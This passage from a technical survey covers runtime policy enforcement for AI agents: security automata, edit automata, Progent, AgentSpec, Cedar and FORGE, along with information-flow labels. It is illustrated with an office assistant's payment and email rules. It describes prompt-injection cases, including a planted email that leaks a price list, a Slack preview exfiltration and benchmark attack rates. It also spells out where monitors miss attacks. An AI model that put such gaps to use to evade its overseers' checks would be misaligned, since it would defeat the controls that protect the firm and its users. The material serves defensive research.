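The automaton can store the running total instead of the whole trace, because the total contains everything about the past that matters to R2. If amounts are in whole cents, the total can take 50,001 values, from €0.00 to €500.00. Schneider notes that some safety properties need memory that grows without limit, but expects the policies of real systems to need only a modest amount.

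The `new_day` symbol must come from a clock that the agent can't control, or the agent could reset its own limit. Ray's running example is a similar rule, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, which also requires a trusted clock to supply the date.

The designer must also choose when to update the total. *Trident* checks a rule's condition before the call but updates the stored values only after the tool succeeds, so a transfer that the bank rejects doesn't use up any of the €500. But if the assistant can start a second payment before the first has finished, the enforcement phase would check both against the old total. To prevent this, it would have to handle payments one at a time or set the money aside as soon as it allows each one.

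Schneider's monitors terminate a program that attempts a violation, whereas the enforcement phase of a vigilant agent usually returns a refusal and lets the agent continue. Schneider shows that allowing monitors to choose between these responses wouldn't change which policies they can enforce. If monitors always had to let the program continue, they could not enforce some policies, including certain deadlines.

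### Why refusals cannot produce a ledger entry

R3 requires every payment to be entered in the ledger eventually, which makes it a liveness property. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and no finite trace can show that it won't. However many emails the assistant has sent since it paid the invoice, its next action could still be the ledger entry.

The soundness proof doesn't guarantee that a payment will be followed by its entry. If P contains only traces in which every payment already has its entry, the trace that ends with `pay(supplier, 480)` is outside P, so the enforcement phase must deny this payment and any other that comes before its entry. If P also contains traces in which the entry could still follow, the enforcement phase allows the payment and can't deny any later action for lack of the entry, so the proof establishes only that the entry remains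 possible.

A cleverer check would have the same problem. Suppose a check were sound and fully permissive for R3, and the assistant paid the invoice and then proposed one email after another without end. At each step, the entry could still come next, and R3 allows the trace in which it does, so the check would have to allow the email. The payment would then never get its entry, so the check wouldn't be sound after all. Ray uses this argument to prove that no check of this kind can enforce any policy that isn't a safety property, and shows that making the check's decisions partly random doesn't help.

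In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, an automaton can forbid a seller who has received a payment from doing anything except deliver the service. It can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop. Similarly, the firm could deny the assistant every action after a payment except the ledger entry, but the assistant could still do nothing.

#### Adding a deadline

R3 becomes enforceable in a weaker sense if it has a deadline, such as "the entry must be among the ten actions after the payment". The bad event is now the execution of a tenth action after a payment without an entry. The automaton counts the actions since each payment that still lacks an entry. Once a count reaches nine, it allows only that payment's entry. Because the assistant makes payments one at a time, no two deadlines fall on the same step, so the automaton never requires two entries at once.

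A deadline measured in steps should count only executed actions. If refusals also counted, the assistant could miss the deadline by repeatedly proposing other actions, and the enforcement phase could prevent this only by shutting it down. Schneider gives such a deadline as an example of a policy that a monitor can enforce by terminating a program but not by notifying it and letting it continue.

Stopping the agent still doesn't write the ledger entry. If the assistant pays the invoice and stops three actions later, it never reaches the tenth action, so it hasn't broken the deadline as stated above. Ligatti and colleagues classify a similar rule differently, as a mixture of safety and liveness. Their rule requires a program to release a resource, and to do so within ten steps of acquiring it. They call it a mixture because a trace that ends after eight steps without a release doesn't satisfy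 the rule, but an extension of that trace could. The firm presumably also wants its ledger entry to exist even if the assistant stops early.

A mechanism that can only terminate the agent cannot enforce a policy that requires the agent to perform a certain action before it terminates. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, discusses policies of this kind. If a monitor terminated the program to stop an impending violation, the termination would itself violate the policy.

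Deadlines measured in time are even harder to enforce. A requirement to act within an hour of a payment is a safety property, because it is violated when the hour runs out. But a monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can stop the steps that lead to a violation, and Schneider points out that nothing can stop time. Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers could respond to a missed deadline only because they could take actions of their own.

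The firm could also require the ledger entry to come before the payment, which it can enforce with refusals alone. If the policy denies any payment that doesn't yet have a ledger entry, every executed payment has one. This is a safety property, and it implies R3. But the policy also blocks an assistant that pays first and records the payment immediately afterwards, which R3 allows. The ledger may also list a payment that the bank then rejects, and someone would have to correct it. Schneider notes that, in general, a monitor for a stronger policy also enforces the weaker one but may forbid harmless executions.

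### Edit automata

Ligatti and colleagues study monitors that can change a program's sequence of actions. They compare four kinds:

- A truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitors.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can do all of these.

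The benefit of the extra powers depends on how strictly transparency is defined. Under "precise" enforcement, the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant execution before it handles the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of automaton can precisely enforce exactly the safety properties. Suppose a policy rejects a sequence but accepts some continuation of it. The monitor has to alter the sequence in case the program stops there. But if the program goes on to complete the accepted continuation, the monitor has already altered a compliant execution.

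The limit is less strict if the monitor has information about the program. For example, if another tool has already edited the program so that it closes all its files before exiting, the monitor can let the program open a file, which it is sure to close. A language model's later actions can't be guaranteed in this way, but the harness's might be, if its ordinary code always recorded a payment after making one.

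Edit automata can do much more under "effective" enforcement, which requires only that the monitor's output be equivalent to a compliant input. Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any property that a program can check on a single, finite execution. The automaton holds back all actions until the sequence so far satisfies the property, and then releases them together. For R3, it would hold the €480 payment until the assistant proposed the matching ledger entry, and then carry out both. If the assistant never proposed the entry, the payment would never leave the firm.

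A practical drawback of this construction is that everything after a held payment also waits, including the email summary. If the assistant proposes payments A and B and then the entry for A, all three actions wait for the entry for B. A more specialised automaton can delay fewer actions. In one of the paper's examples, a customer takes apples from a market and pays for them. If the customer pays first, the automaton holds the payment but lets the customer browse. It releases the payment and the apples together once the customer takes the right number.

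A more basic problem is that agents usually need the result of one action before they choose the next. The assistant may need the bank's reference number to write the ledger entry, but the bank issues a number only when it receives the payment. Ligatti and colleagues say that precise enforcement is often the right standard for interactive programs, in which an action must return a value before the program continues. Ray makes a related point about actions that can't be undone. An edit automaton can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" because it can delay the payment. A check that must either release or block the payment can't do this, and letting it substitute another action doesn't enable it to enforce any more policies.

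Insertion suits the ledger better than delay. The enforcement phase could release the payment, write the ledger entry as soon as the receipt arrived, and suppress the assistant's own entry if one came later. The result would be equivalent to a compliant trace if the firm doesn't mind who writes the entry or exactly when. But the enforcement phase would need permission to write to the ledger and enough information to fill in the entry, and the firm would have to trust it with both. Ligatti and colleagues warn that a monitor can't insert an action that requires data it doesn't have, such as a password. In the office, the missing data might be the purchase's budget category. The ledger must also be working, because no automaton can guarantee that another system will accept an entry.

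*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies edit automata to agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Its examples include dropping calls that exceed a rate limit, removing suspicious text from a call's arguments and inserting a request for user confirmation before a high-risk operation. However, the formal definition lists only allow, suppress and modify as responses. An inserted confirmation request would have to count as a modification of the call, or the definition would need a fourth response.

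### What a program can decide

A monitor also has to be able to compute its verdicts. This is often easy for a single proposal. Checking a payment against R2, for example, takes one addition and one comparison. But to certify in advance that a program will never exceed the limit, the enforcement phase would have to account for every input and every step of a run that might never end. No algorithm can do this for all programs, for the same reason Bonatti and colleagues gave for their agents. Hamlen and colleagues explain that monitors avoid the problem by waiting until a forbidden event is about to occur.

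*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) writes the claim "some input makes this program violate the policy" as ∃*w* R(*a*, *w*), where *a* is the program, *w* is an input together with a number of steps, and R is a check that always finishes. One successful attack proves this claim, but no finite list of failed attacks proves the program safe, because safety is a claim about every *w*. A better attacker, such as a language model that has learned from every known exploit, finds more attacks. But Kang and Kim prove that any such search with a computable limit on its length will still find no attack on infinitely many unsafe programs. Some programs can still be proved safe, but no method gives the right answer for every program.

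The advantage of checking single proposals disappears if the proposal is itself a program. Suppose the assistant has a tool that runs scripts, and it proposes a script that might make payments. Deciding whether to allow the call now requires predicting everything the script could do, which the monitor was meant to avoid. The firm can avoid this prediction by applying the check inside the tool, so that each payment the script attempts is a separate proposal. Alternatively, the enforcement phase can deny any script that it can't show to be harmless, but this also blocks some harmless scripts.

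Waiting also fails when a program's later behavior determines whether an action is allowed. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service may lend the resource to another. Ideally, a monitor would block the signal if the first program might use the resource again, but no algorithm can decide this for every program. If the monitor instead waits for the forbidden use, two programs may already hold the resource, and it is too late to prevent the violation.

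Ray proves that for some policy languages no algorithm can decide whether a given policy would ever deny anything. This is true even with only two counters, if rules can raise them, lower them and test them for zero, because a policy can then imitate any computer program. An algorithm can decide the question for a simpler language, in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. R2 fits this language if each day has its own counter, instead of one counter that resets at midnight. A firm that wants to test its policy for mistakes before using it therefore has reason to keep the policy language simple.

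### Guarantees relative to the encoded policy

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, combine soundness and permissiveness in one theorem. They call an action feasible if it meets every condition in a list that covers authorisation, tools, data, budget, saved output, human approval and audit records. They also give each action a risk score and set a ceiling on it. The admissible actions in a given situation are

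A = {*a* : *a* is feasible and risk(*a*) ≤ ceiling}.

By the theorem, the check admits only feasible actions, and it admits every feasible action within the ceiling. The second property is called "maximal permissiveness relative to the encoded policy".

Both parts of the theorem follow directly from the definition of A, as stated in the proof. The theorem correctly describes what the check should compute, but it gives no evidence that the conditions are the right ones or that the facts supplied to them are true. It also covers only one situation at a time, so it doesn't show that a series of admissible actions will complete the task.

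A less obvious result in the paper is about combining policies. Suppose the firm gives the assistant a budget of €500 and the use of email, payments and the ledger. The accounts department gives it a budget of €300, allows only payments and the ledger, and requires human approval. The combined policy takes the smaller budget (€300), the tools on both lists (payments and the ledger) and any approval that either policy requires. Tripathi and colleagues prove that this is the least restrictive policy that satisfies both, meaning that any other policy that does so is at least as strict in every component. Adding a policy can therefore never give the agent more authority, and every restriction in the combined policy comes from at least one of the originals.

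The same paper separates wrong decisions from wrong facts. Let *c* be the true situation and ĉ the description of it that reaches the check. Then

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(ĉ ≠ *c*) + Pr(unsafe action allowed | ĉ = *c*).

The theorem and the paper's tests cover only the last term, the risk of a wrong decision based on correct facts. A wrong label on the price list belongs to the first term. Tripathi and colleagues use this distinction to interpret the remaining failures in their evaluation, where the system intervened in 94.8% of policy-violating events and completed 86.9% of tasks.

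The encoded policy may differ from what its owner meant, even when the facts and decisions are correct. Suppose the firm's programmer writes R2 as a limit on calls to `pay`, but the assistant also has a tool for scheduling bank transfers. The automaton enforces the encoded rule perfectly while the assistant schedules a transfer of €2,000. Schneider saw the same difficulty in the rule against sending messages after reading a file. That rule works only if the definition of "send" includes every way the program can send a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

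## How a policy is written and an action judged

The automaton for R2 reads symbols such as `pay(p, v)`, but a language model outputs text. The policy engine, the part of the enforcement phase that takes a proposed action and returns a verdict, converts that text into a form its rules can test. These rules may test only the call itself or also, as R2 requires, the agent's earlier actions.

### From proposal to verdict

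Suppose the assistant proposes to pay the €480 invoice. The engine first puts the call in a standard form with every argument filled in. The supplier's name becomes an account number, and the amount becomes a number of cents. Without this step, the engine might read "1.000" as one euro while the bank reads it as a thousand, and a payment far over the limit would go through. *From Intent to Execution Grant* requires the engine to judge the final, complete version of the action instead of an earlier plan, because details can change between the two.

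Next, the engine gathers facts. It gets the tool, the payee and the amount from the call. Other facts come from the trace, the agent's verified identity and the firm's records, such as its list of suppliers.

A missing fact can change the verdict, depending on how the rule is worded. Datalog, the rule language used in FORGE, treats any statement it can't derive as false. If the price list has lost its label, a rule against sending files labelled "confidential" will allow it to be sent, but a rule against sending files not labelled "public" will block it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* classifies evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and counts only valid evidence towards an approval.

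The engine then evaluates the rules, which may conflict. If the firm permits payments of up to €500 but forbids payments to accounts it suspects of fraud, a €480 payment to a suspect account matches both rules. Under "deny overrides", one matching prohibition outweighs any number of permissions. If no rule matches, the engine applies a default. When the default is to refuse, the agent cannot use a tool that the policy's author did not anticipate.

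Rules can also fail to evaluate, for instance because a record lacks a field. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, skips such a rule, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). Skipping a permission is safe because the request falls back to the default refusal, but if a prohibition is skipped, a permission it would have overridden may stand. Cedar's validator can catch some of these mistakes before the policy is used.

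The engine can return four kinds of verdict:

- Allow: the tool runs.
- Refuse: the tool doesn't run, and the agent either receives an explanation or has to stop.
- Alter: the engine changes the call or runs a different action.
- Ask: a person decides.

An "allow" decision should authorize one action, and only once. *From Intent to Execution Grant* turns the decision into a permit that becomes invalid once used. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permit at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded.

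Finally, the engine records the decision. Kaptein and colleagues would store the agent's identity, its path so far, the shared state, the proposed action, the result and the version of the policy in force. Because their policies are deterministic, an auditor can repeat the evaluation and should get the same result. They warn that such a record contains the sensitive data it is meant to protect. In the office, it would include the rejected email with the price list.

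### Rules over tool names and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write a policy as a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, under conditions on the call's arguments. In a simplified version of their notation, the firm might write:

```
allow  read_emails
allow  pay         when amount <= 500
allow  send_email
forbid send_email  when not (to match ".*@firm\.example$")
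```

Progent checks a call against the rules for its tool, starting with the prohibitions. It applies the first rule whose conditions are met and blocks the call if no rule matches. These rules stop the price list from going to an outside address, but they also stop a harmless reply to a supplier because they check the address, not whether the content is confidential.

Each rule can specify whether Progent responds to a refusal by ending the run, asking the user, or returning a message to the agent. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's original task, so that the agent can carry on.

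An organisation can also put a fixed set of rules above the rules for each task. If a fixed rule matches a call, Progent follows it, and otherwise it applies the task's rules. A task's rules therefore can't lift the organisation's prohibitions or forbid anything it explicitly allows. Under Shi and colleagues' algorithm, a task rule can allow a call that matches no fixed rule, although the fixed set alone would block that call. This contradicts their statement that the two sets together never allow more than the fixed set alone.

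#### Narrowing and widening a policy

A single fixed policy covering every task would have to be very broad, so Progent has a language model draft rules for each task and revise them as the agent learns more. An attacker could influence these revisions through the untrusted text the model reads, so Progent compares each new version of the policy with the old one.

Progent applies a policy revision automatically if it narrows the policy, meaning that the new policy allows no call that the old one didn't. A revision that leaves the set of allowed calls unchanged also counts as narrowing. Any other revision counts as widening and requires approval.

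Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ allows and P blocks. Suppose P allows payments of up to €500:

- If P′ allows only a payment of €480 to this supplier, a counterexample would need an amount equal to 480 and greater than 500. None exists, so P′ is a narrowing.
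- If P′ raises the limit to €1,000, a payment of €750 is a counterexample, so P′ is a widening.
- If P′ removes five tools and adds one, it is also a widening, even if it allows fewer calls in total.

If the planted email causes the drafting model to permit emails to the attacker's address, the solver detects the new permission and Progent requires approval. But the solver can't determine whether the permission is legitimate. In the paper's main example, a to-do list in an email leads the agent to post a summary on Slack, which requires new tools, and a later email contains an attack that also requires a new tool. Whoever approves the changes has to distinguish the legitimate task from the attack. On the AgentDojo benchmark, which tests agents on everyday tasks with instructions planted in their data, only 6% of updates needed approval.

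On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Every widening of the policy was approved automatically in these runs, so the figures reflect the quality of the drafted rules, not the protection from the solver check. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% when the initial policy stayed fixed, and zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every widening.

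Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the tool calls a task requires, such as one that steers an agent towards the attacker's product when several products would be valid choices. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

Developers can use the same kind of comparison when they reorganise a policy by hand. *Cedar* (2024) describes how to translate Cedar policies into logic so that a developer can confirm that the reorganised rules grant the same permissions as before.

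### Triggers and responses in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a list of conditions and one or more responses. The office policy has no rule about who receives a payment, so the firm might add one:

```
rule @check_payee
trigger pay
check   !is_known_supplier
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the assistant proposes a payment to an unknown account, AgentSpec pauses and asks the user whether to proceed. It can also stop the assistant, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider its plan.

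A trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of a task. A rule triggered at the end of a task could partly enforce R3 by finding payments without a ledger entry and writing the missing entries. The rule would have no effect if the assistant crashed before finishing.

If an action triggers no rule, AgentSpec allows it, whereas Progent would block it. If the only rules were for `pay`, AgentSpec would therefore allow scheduled bank transfers of any size.

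Much of the work is writing the conditions, which are ordinary Python functions. In tests with a simulated household robot, one rule stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto any object not on a list of those that can safely get wet. This rule prevented 96 risky scenarios. With all its rules active, the robot carried out no hazardous instructions in any of ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

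There were more false alarms with a programming agent, which tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of them, and the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. Wang and colleagues had written the rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks, so the results don't show how well the rules would handle unfamiliar risks. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task.

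### A refund cap and its limits

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, proposes checking tool calls at a gateway outside the agent. One example is a Cedar rule for refunds. Cedar rules specify who may do what to which resource, and under which conditions. The condition on the refund amount is `context.input.amount < 500`.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses almost the same rule to implement a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule blocks a refund of exactly $500, so even this short policy doesn't quite match its requirement.

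A larger problem is that the rule checks each refund separately, so an agent can issue twenty refunds of $499, a total of $9,980, without breaking it. Brooker also describes a policy that allows only one refund per order, which no condition on the amount of a single call can express.

Lowering the cap doesn't solve the problem for R2. The assistant needs a cap of at least €480 to pay the invoice, and whatever the cap, it can make any number of payments, so the total has no limit.

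AWS has since added rules that depend on history. According to *Temporal policies*, a rule can require an earlier approval, limit how often an action runs within a period, or keep a running total below a threshold. In one example, an agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it looked up earlier in the same session, which prevents transfers to account numbers the model made up. The history covers only one session, so if the firm starts a new session for each task, a running total of payments won't include those made in earlier tasks.

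### Policies on paths

In the framework of Kaptein and colleagues, each policy *j* assigns the next action a probability of violation π*ⱼ*, which can depend on the path so far. One of their example policies scores any message sent outside the organisation by taking the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has accessed and dividing it by the top of the scale. If the price list is at level 4 out of 5, every external email the assistant sends after opening it scores 0.8, including a thank-you note.

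The policy engine combines the scores into

v = 1 − ∏*ⱼ*(1 − π*ⱼ*).

If violations of the policies are independent, v is the probability that the action violates at least one of them. A score of 1 from any policy makes v equal to 1, so the formula amounts to "deny overrides" when all scores are 0 or 1. With intermediate scores, several low scores can produce a high v. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give v ≈ 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would block. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem and recommend running new policies in log-only mode before enforcing them.

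The organisation chooses the thresholds at which the engine allows the action, pauses the task or ends it. During a pause, the engine may give the agent a hint or ask a person for approval. The aim is to complete as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations within a set limit.

A path can have thousands of steps, but the engine rarely needs to reread it. It can keep a short summary, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. The running total in the automaton for R2 is one such summary. Checks that depend only on the agent's registration, such as whether it has a documented owner, can run once before the task begins.

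The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its probabilities would need calibration against records of real violations, and the company behind its reference implementation currently treats the scores as measures of severity.

### The event graph and Datalog rules in FORGE

A summary such as the highest sensitivity level can be too coarse, because it shows that the assistant has opened something confidential but not whether a particular email depends on it. FORGE, the system described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, therefore keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow from one of these events to another means that the first may have influenced the second.

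The order of events determines the graph's arrows. Anything a component produces comes after that component's earlier events, a message comes before anything its recipient produces after reading it, and a tool call comes before its result. If two assistants work at the same time and exchange nothing, the graph doesn't link their actions, although a log would list one before the other.

FORGE can't determine which parts of its input a language model used, so it links each reply to every message in the model's history. The unnecessary links can make it refuse actions needlessly, but omitting a necessary one can hide a violation.

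The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. The conclusion of a rule stands on the left, `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Suppose the firm requires a manager's approval for every payment:

```
Before(x, y) :- DependsOn(x, y).
Before(x, y) :- DependsOn(x, z), Before(z, y).
Approved(a)  :- Before(a, e), ManagerApproval(e).
Deny(a)      :- Payment(a), not Approved(a).
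```

The first two rules follow the arrows back through any number of steps. The third checks for an approval among the events that led to the payment, and the fourth denies the payment if there is none. A complete version would also match the approval to the invoice number, so that an old approval couldn't authorise a new payment.

#### Why the rules always yield a verdict

The Datalog engine starts with a finite set of facts and applies the rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new. Basic Datalog rules can only recombine names already present, so with *n* names, a relation between *k* things can hold in at most *nᵏ* cases. The process must therefore stop. For a fixed policy, the running time is at most polynomial in the number of facts.

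The word "not" could make a policy ambiguous. If one rule allowed an action unless a second denied it, and the second denied it unless the first allowed it, either verdict would be consistent with the rules. FORGE uses stratified negation, which rules out such circular dependencies. In the example above, the engine works out every case of `Approved` before it evaluates `not Approved`, so the result is unique.

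These guarantees cover the basic language. FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, including language models, which may give a wrong answer or never return. Arithmetic needs care too, because a rule that adds one to its own result could produce new numbers forever.

#### How FORGE reaches a decision

When the agent proposes an action, FORGE identifies the message that led to it and waits until the graph contains everything the action may depend on. It then adds facts about the action and the verified identity behind it, and evaluates the policy. If the rules derive "deny", FORGE blocks the action and returns an explanation, even if they also derive "allow". If they derive only "allow", it releases the action. If they derive neither, it applies a default chosen by the operator. FORGE can also alter some web requests, for example by adding a password or key so that the agent doesn't need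 to hold it.

### The daily limit in two forms

R2 can now take two forms. The stateless form looks only at the proposed payment, while the history-aware form adds up the day's earlier payments. Both versions below assume that the default is to allow and that amounts are positive:

```
// stateless
Deny(a)  :- Payment(a, v), v > 500.

// history-aware
Spent(s) :- s = sum v : { PaidToday(_, v) }.
Deny(a)  :- Payment(a, v), Spent(s), s + v > 500.
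```

| Proposal | Stateless | History-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €480 | allow, since 480 ≤ 500 | allow, since 0 + 480 ≤ 500 |
| Pay €30, same day | allow, since 30 ≤ 500 | deny, since 480 + 30 > 500 |
| Total paid | €510 | €480 |

The stateless form enforces a different policy, a limit of €500 per payment. The history-aware form enforces R2 as long as `PaidToday` is complete. FORGE has no built-in notion of time, so the firm would have to use timestamps to work out which payments were made that day. FORGE also guarantees only that the graph contains the events the proposal may depend on, so the graph may omit a payment that a colleague's assistant made a moment earlier.

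### FORGE in two real agent systems

FORGE's developers tested it with GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. Their policy blocks `git push`, the command that publishes code, until security scans have covered every recent edit. In one scenario, the agent wrote a search function with a flaw that would let attackers tamper with the database. The code passed the ordinary tests, but FORGE blocked the push and told the agent to run a scan. The scan found the flaw, and FORGE allowed the push after the agent fixed the code and the required scans passed.

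This policy relies on the graph because a scan counts only if it depends on the edit, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing afterwards. Another rule adds up the lines changed since the last successful scan, much as R2 adds up payments, and blocks further edits once the total exceeds 1,000.

The other deployment used OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people and keeps a shared memory, so something a user mentions in private can appear in an answer to that user's manager. The developers split the assistant into four agents and allowed queries in only four of the twelve possible directions between them.

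In their scenario, the manager's agent asks whether a user called Alex is free that week. The private agent's first reply mentions medical appointments, a family dinner and stress over a failed pitch. Under one rule, a language model checks whether the reply gives reasons for Alex's absence, and FORGE rejects the reply. On the second attempt, the model rewriting the reply receives only the rejected version and the objection, not the original records, and returns just the times. The developers acknowledge that the checking model could miss a cleverly worded detail. Another rule allows project data to be released to a client only if the graph contains a vice-president's approval, and this check uses no language model.

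### Violations, task success and overhead

The developers also tested FORGE in several sets of experiments. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without FORGE and then with it. The AgentDojo agents received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results in both conditions.

| Test | Violations or successful attacks | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
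| Leaking secret files by email | 5 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5.3 s → 7.6–11.1 s |
| Drug-safety research | 40 → 0 | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 s → 67.3 s |
| Airline customer service | not counted | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 s → 70.7 s |
| Retail customer service | not counted | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 s → 63.6 s |
| AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 s → 7.7 s |

In the email test, the unprotected agent was told not to leak data but sent the secret files to the attacker in all five trials. In the drug-safety test, several agents answered questions about medicines using a US government database, and each needed approval before accessing it. Without FORGE, they made 40 requests without approval in 15 trials. With FORGE, the monitor blocked 40 such attempts, and the agents then obtained approval and finished the work. The email test in particular is very small, but the difference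 is large.

Enforcement helped the airline agents complete their tasks. The gain came mainly from combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one action. In those cases, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, which suggests that refusals often helped the agent recover. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

The benchmark mostly checks the final state of the database, so these success rates don't directly measure compliance. The policy forbids looking up products before verifying the customer's identity, but the agent did this in 17 of the unprotected retail trials, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

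On AgentDojo, FORGE stopped most attacks but also prevented many legitimate tasks, and how many it prevented depended heavily on the policy. Agents completed 62.5% of tasks with the policy used in the table, which traces where individual arguments came from. They completed only 33.2% with a stricter policy, which is triggered by untrusted text anywhere in the agent's context. The rate of successful attacks was similar with both.

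The check takes little time. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Much of the extra time in the email and drug-safety tests came from the model's additional work after a refusal.

AgentDojo's scoring counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked every harmful call. Without these, the attack success rate under the looser policy falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. In all the remaining cases, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, which requires no tool call. The planted email could distort the office assistant's summary in the same way, without the assistant proposing an action for the monitor to check.

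## Tracking where an action's data came from

A check of R1 that reads only the outgoing email would have to spot every version of the price list, because the assistant can reword it, summarise it or encode it as a string of letters that no filter recognises. It would also block harmless messages. The sentence "The M8 bracket costs €4.20" violates R1 if the price came from the confidential list but not if it came from the firm's public website, and the email is identical in both cases.

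Data can also leak through a message to a trusted recipient. Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) describes an agent that reads a spreadsheet containing planted instructions and sends a summary to its own user on Slack, a workplace chat service. Slack automatically opens links in messages to show a preview, so a planted link can carry the spreadsheet's contents to an attacker's server. Invariant Labs demonstrated this leak in two widely used products, whose providers then fixed it.

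Information-flow control labels data at the source and carries the labels along as a program copies, combines and transforms the data. The policy check examines the labels on an outgoing message instead of trying to recognise its contents.

### Labels for confidentiality and trust

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives every piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted" and records whether someone untrusted could have influenced the data. The confidentiality label limits who may receive the data. It can be "public" or "secret" or, more precisely, the set of people allowed to read the data.

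Combined data take the stricter label of each kind. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read *z*:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Combining labels this way is called a join.

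Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for checking a tool call:

- Trusted action: the call may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments come from trusted data.
- Permitted flow: the call may send data only to people who are among the data's permitted readers.

Suppose the firm labels its price list as readable by staff only, and labels each incoming email as untrusted and readable by staff and the sender. After the assistant follows the planted instruction, the labels are:

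| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | trusted | anyone |
| Planted email | untrusted | staff and the sender |
| Price list | trusted | staff |
| Outgoing email, derived from all three | untrusted | staff |

The outside address doesn't belong to a member of staff, so the permitted-flow rule denies the email. A paraphrased or encoded list gets the same label, because the assistant still derived it from the original. The trusted-action rule also denies the email, because untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

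Only the permitted-flow rule implements R1. If the user asked the assistant to send the price list to an outside auditor, the trusted-action rule would allow it because the user deliberately chose it, even though R1 forbids it.

Integrity labels can also fill a gap in the firm's policy, which doesn't restrict who receives a payment. The amount of €480 comes from the user's request, so it is trusted, but an account number copied from an emailed invoice is untrusted. Requiring a trusted account number would stop a payment to the attacker's account, but it would also stop a payment to a genuine supplier unless the assistant got the number from a trusted source, such as the firm's own records.

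### Non-interference

The ideal that label tracking aims at is non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, as *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) recounts. A system has this property if changing its secret inputs makes no difference to what an outsider can observe. Let O(*s*, *p*) be the observable output when the secret input is *s* and the public input is *p*. Non-interference requires

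O(*s*₁, *p*) = O(*s*₂, *p*) for all *s*₁, *s*₂ and *p*.

Integrity requires that untrusted inputs not affect trusted outputs, just as confidentiality requires that secrets not affect observable outputs. For example, the planted email should not affect which payments the assistant makes.

Suppose a supplier offers a part for €100 and the assistant replies, "No, thank you." This run doesn't show whether the reply leaked anything. The assistant may decline all such offers, or it may have declined this one because the confidential list price is €90. To find out, a tester has to repeat the run with the same offer and a different list price. If the reply changes, the two runs together show a violation of non-interference, which neither run could show alone. *Hypercontracts* (2021) therefore classes non-interference as a "hyperproperty", a property of sets of traces. Non-interference fails Schneider's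 first requirement for enforcement, that a policy can be checked on each execution separately. Because a language model's replies are partly random, a tester has to compare the probabilities of an agent's outputs under the two list prices.

Instead of making this comparison, label tracking requires that no data reach a recipient its label excludes, which a monitor can check on a single run. This requirement is sometimes too strict. If the assistant opens the price list and then writes a thank-you note, the note gets the "staff only" label even if the prices had no effect on it.

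The condition can also be too lax, because an action can reveal a secret just by happening. Suppose the user tells the assistant to accept any quote below the list price. The acceptance email needn't contain confidential data, but sending it reveals that the list price is higher than the quote. If the price is one of 1,024 whole-euro amounts, a supplier can work it out exactly by sending ten quotes that each halve the remaining range.

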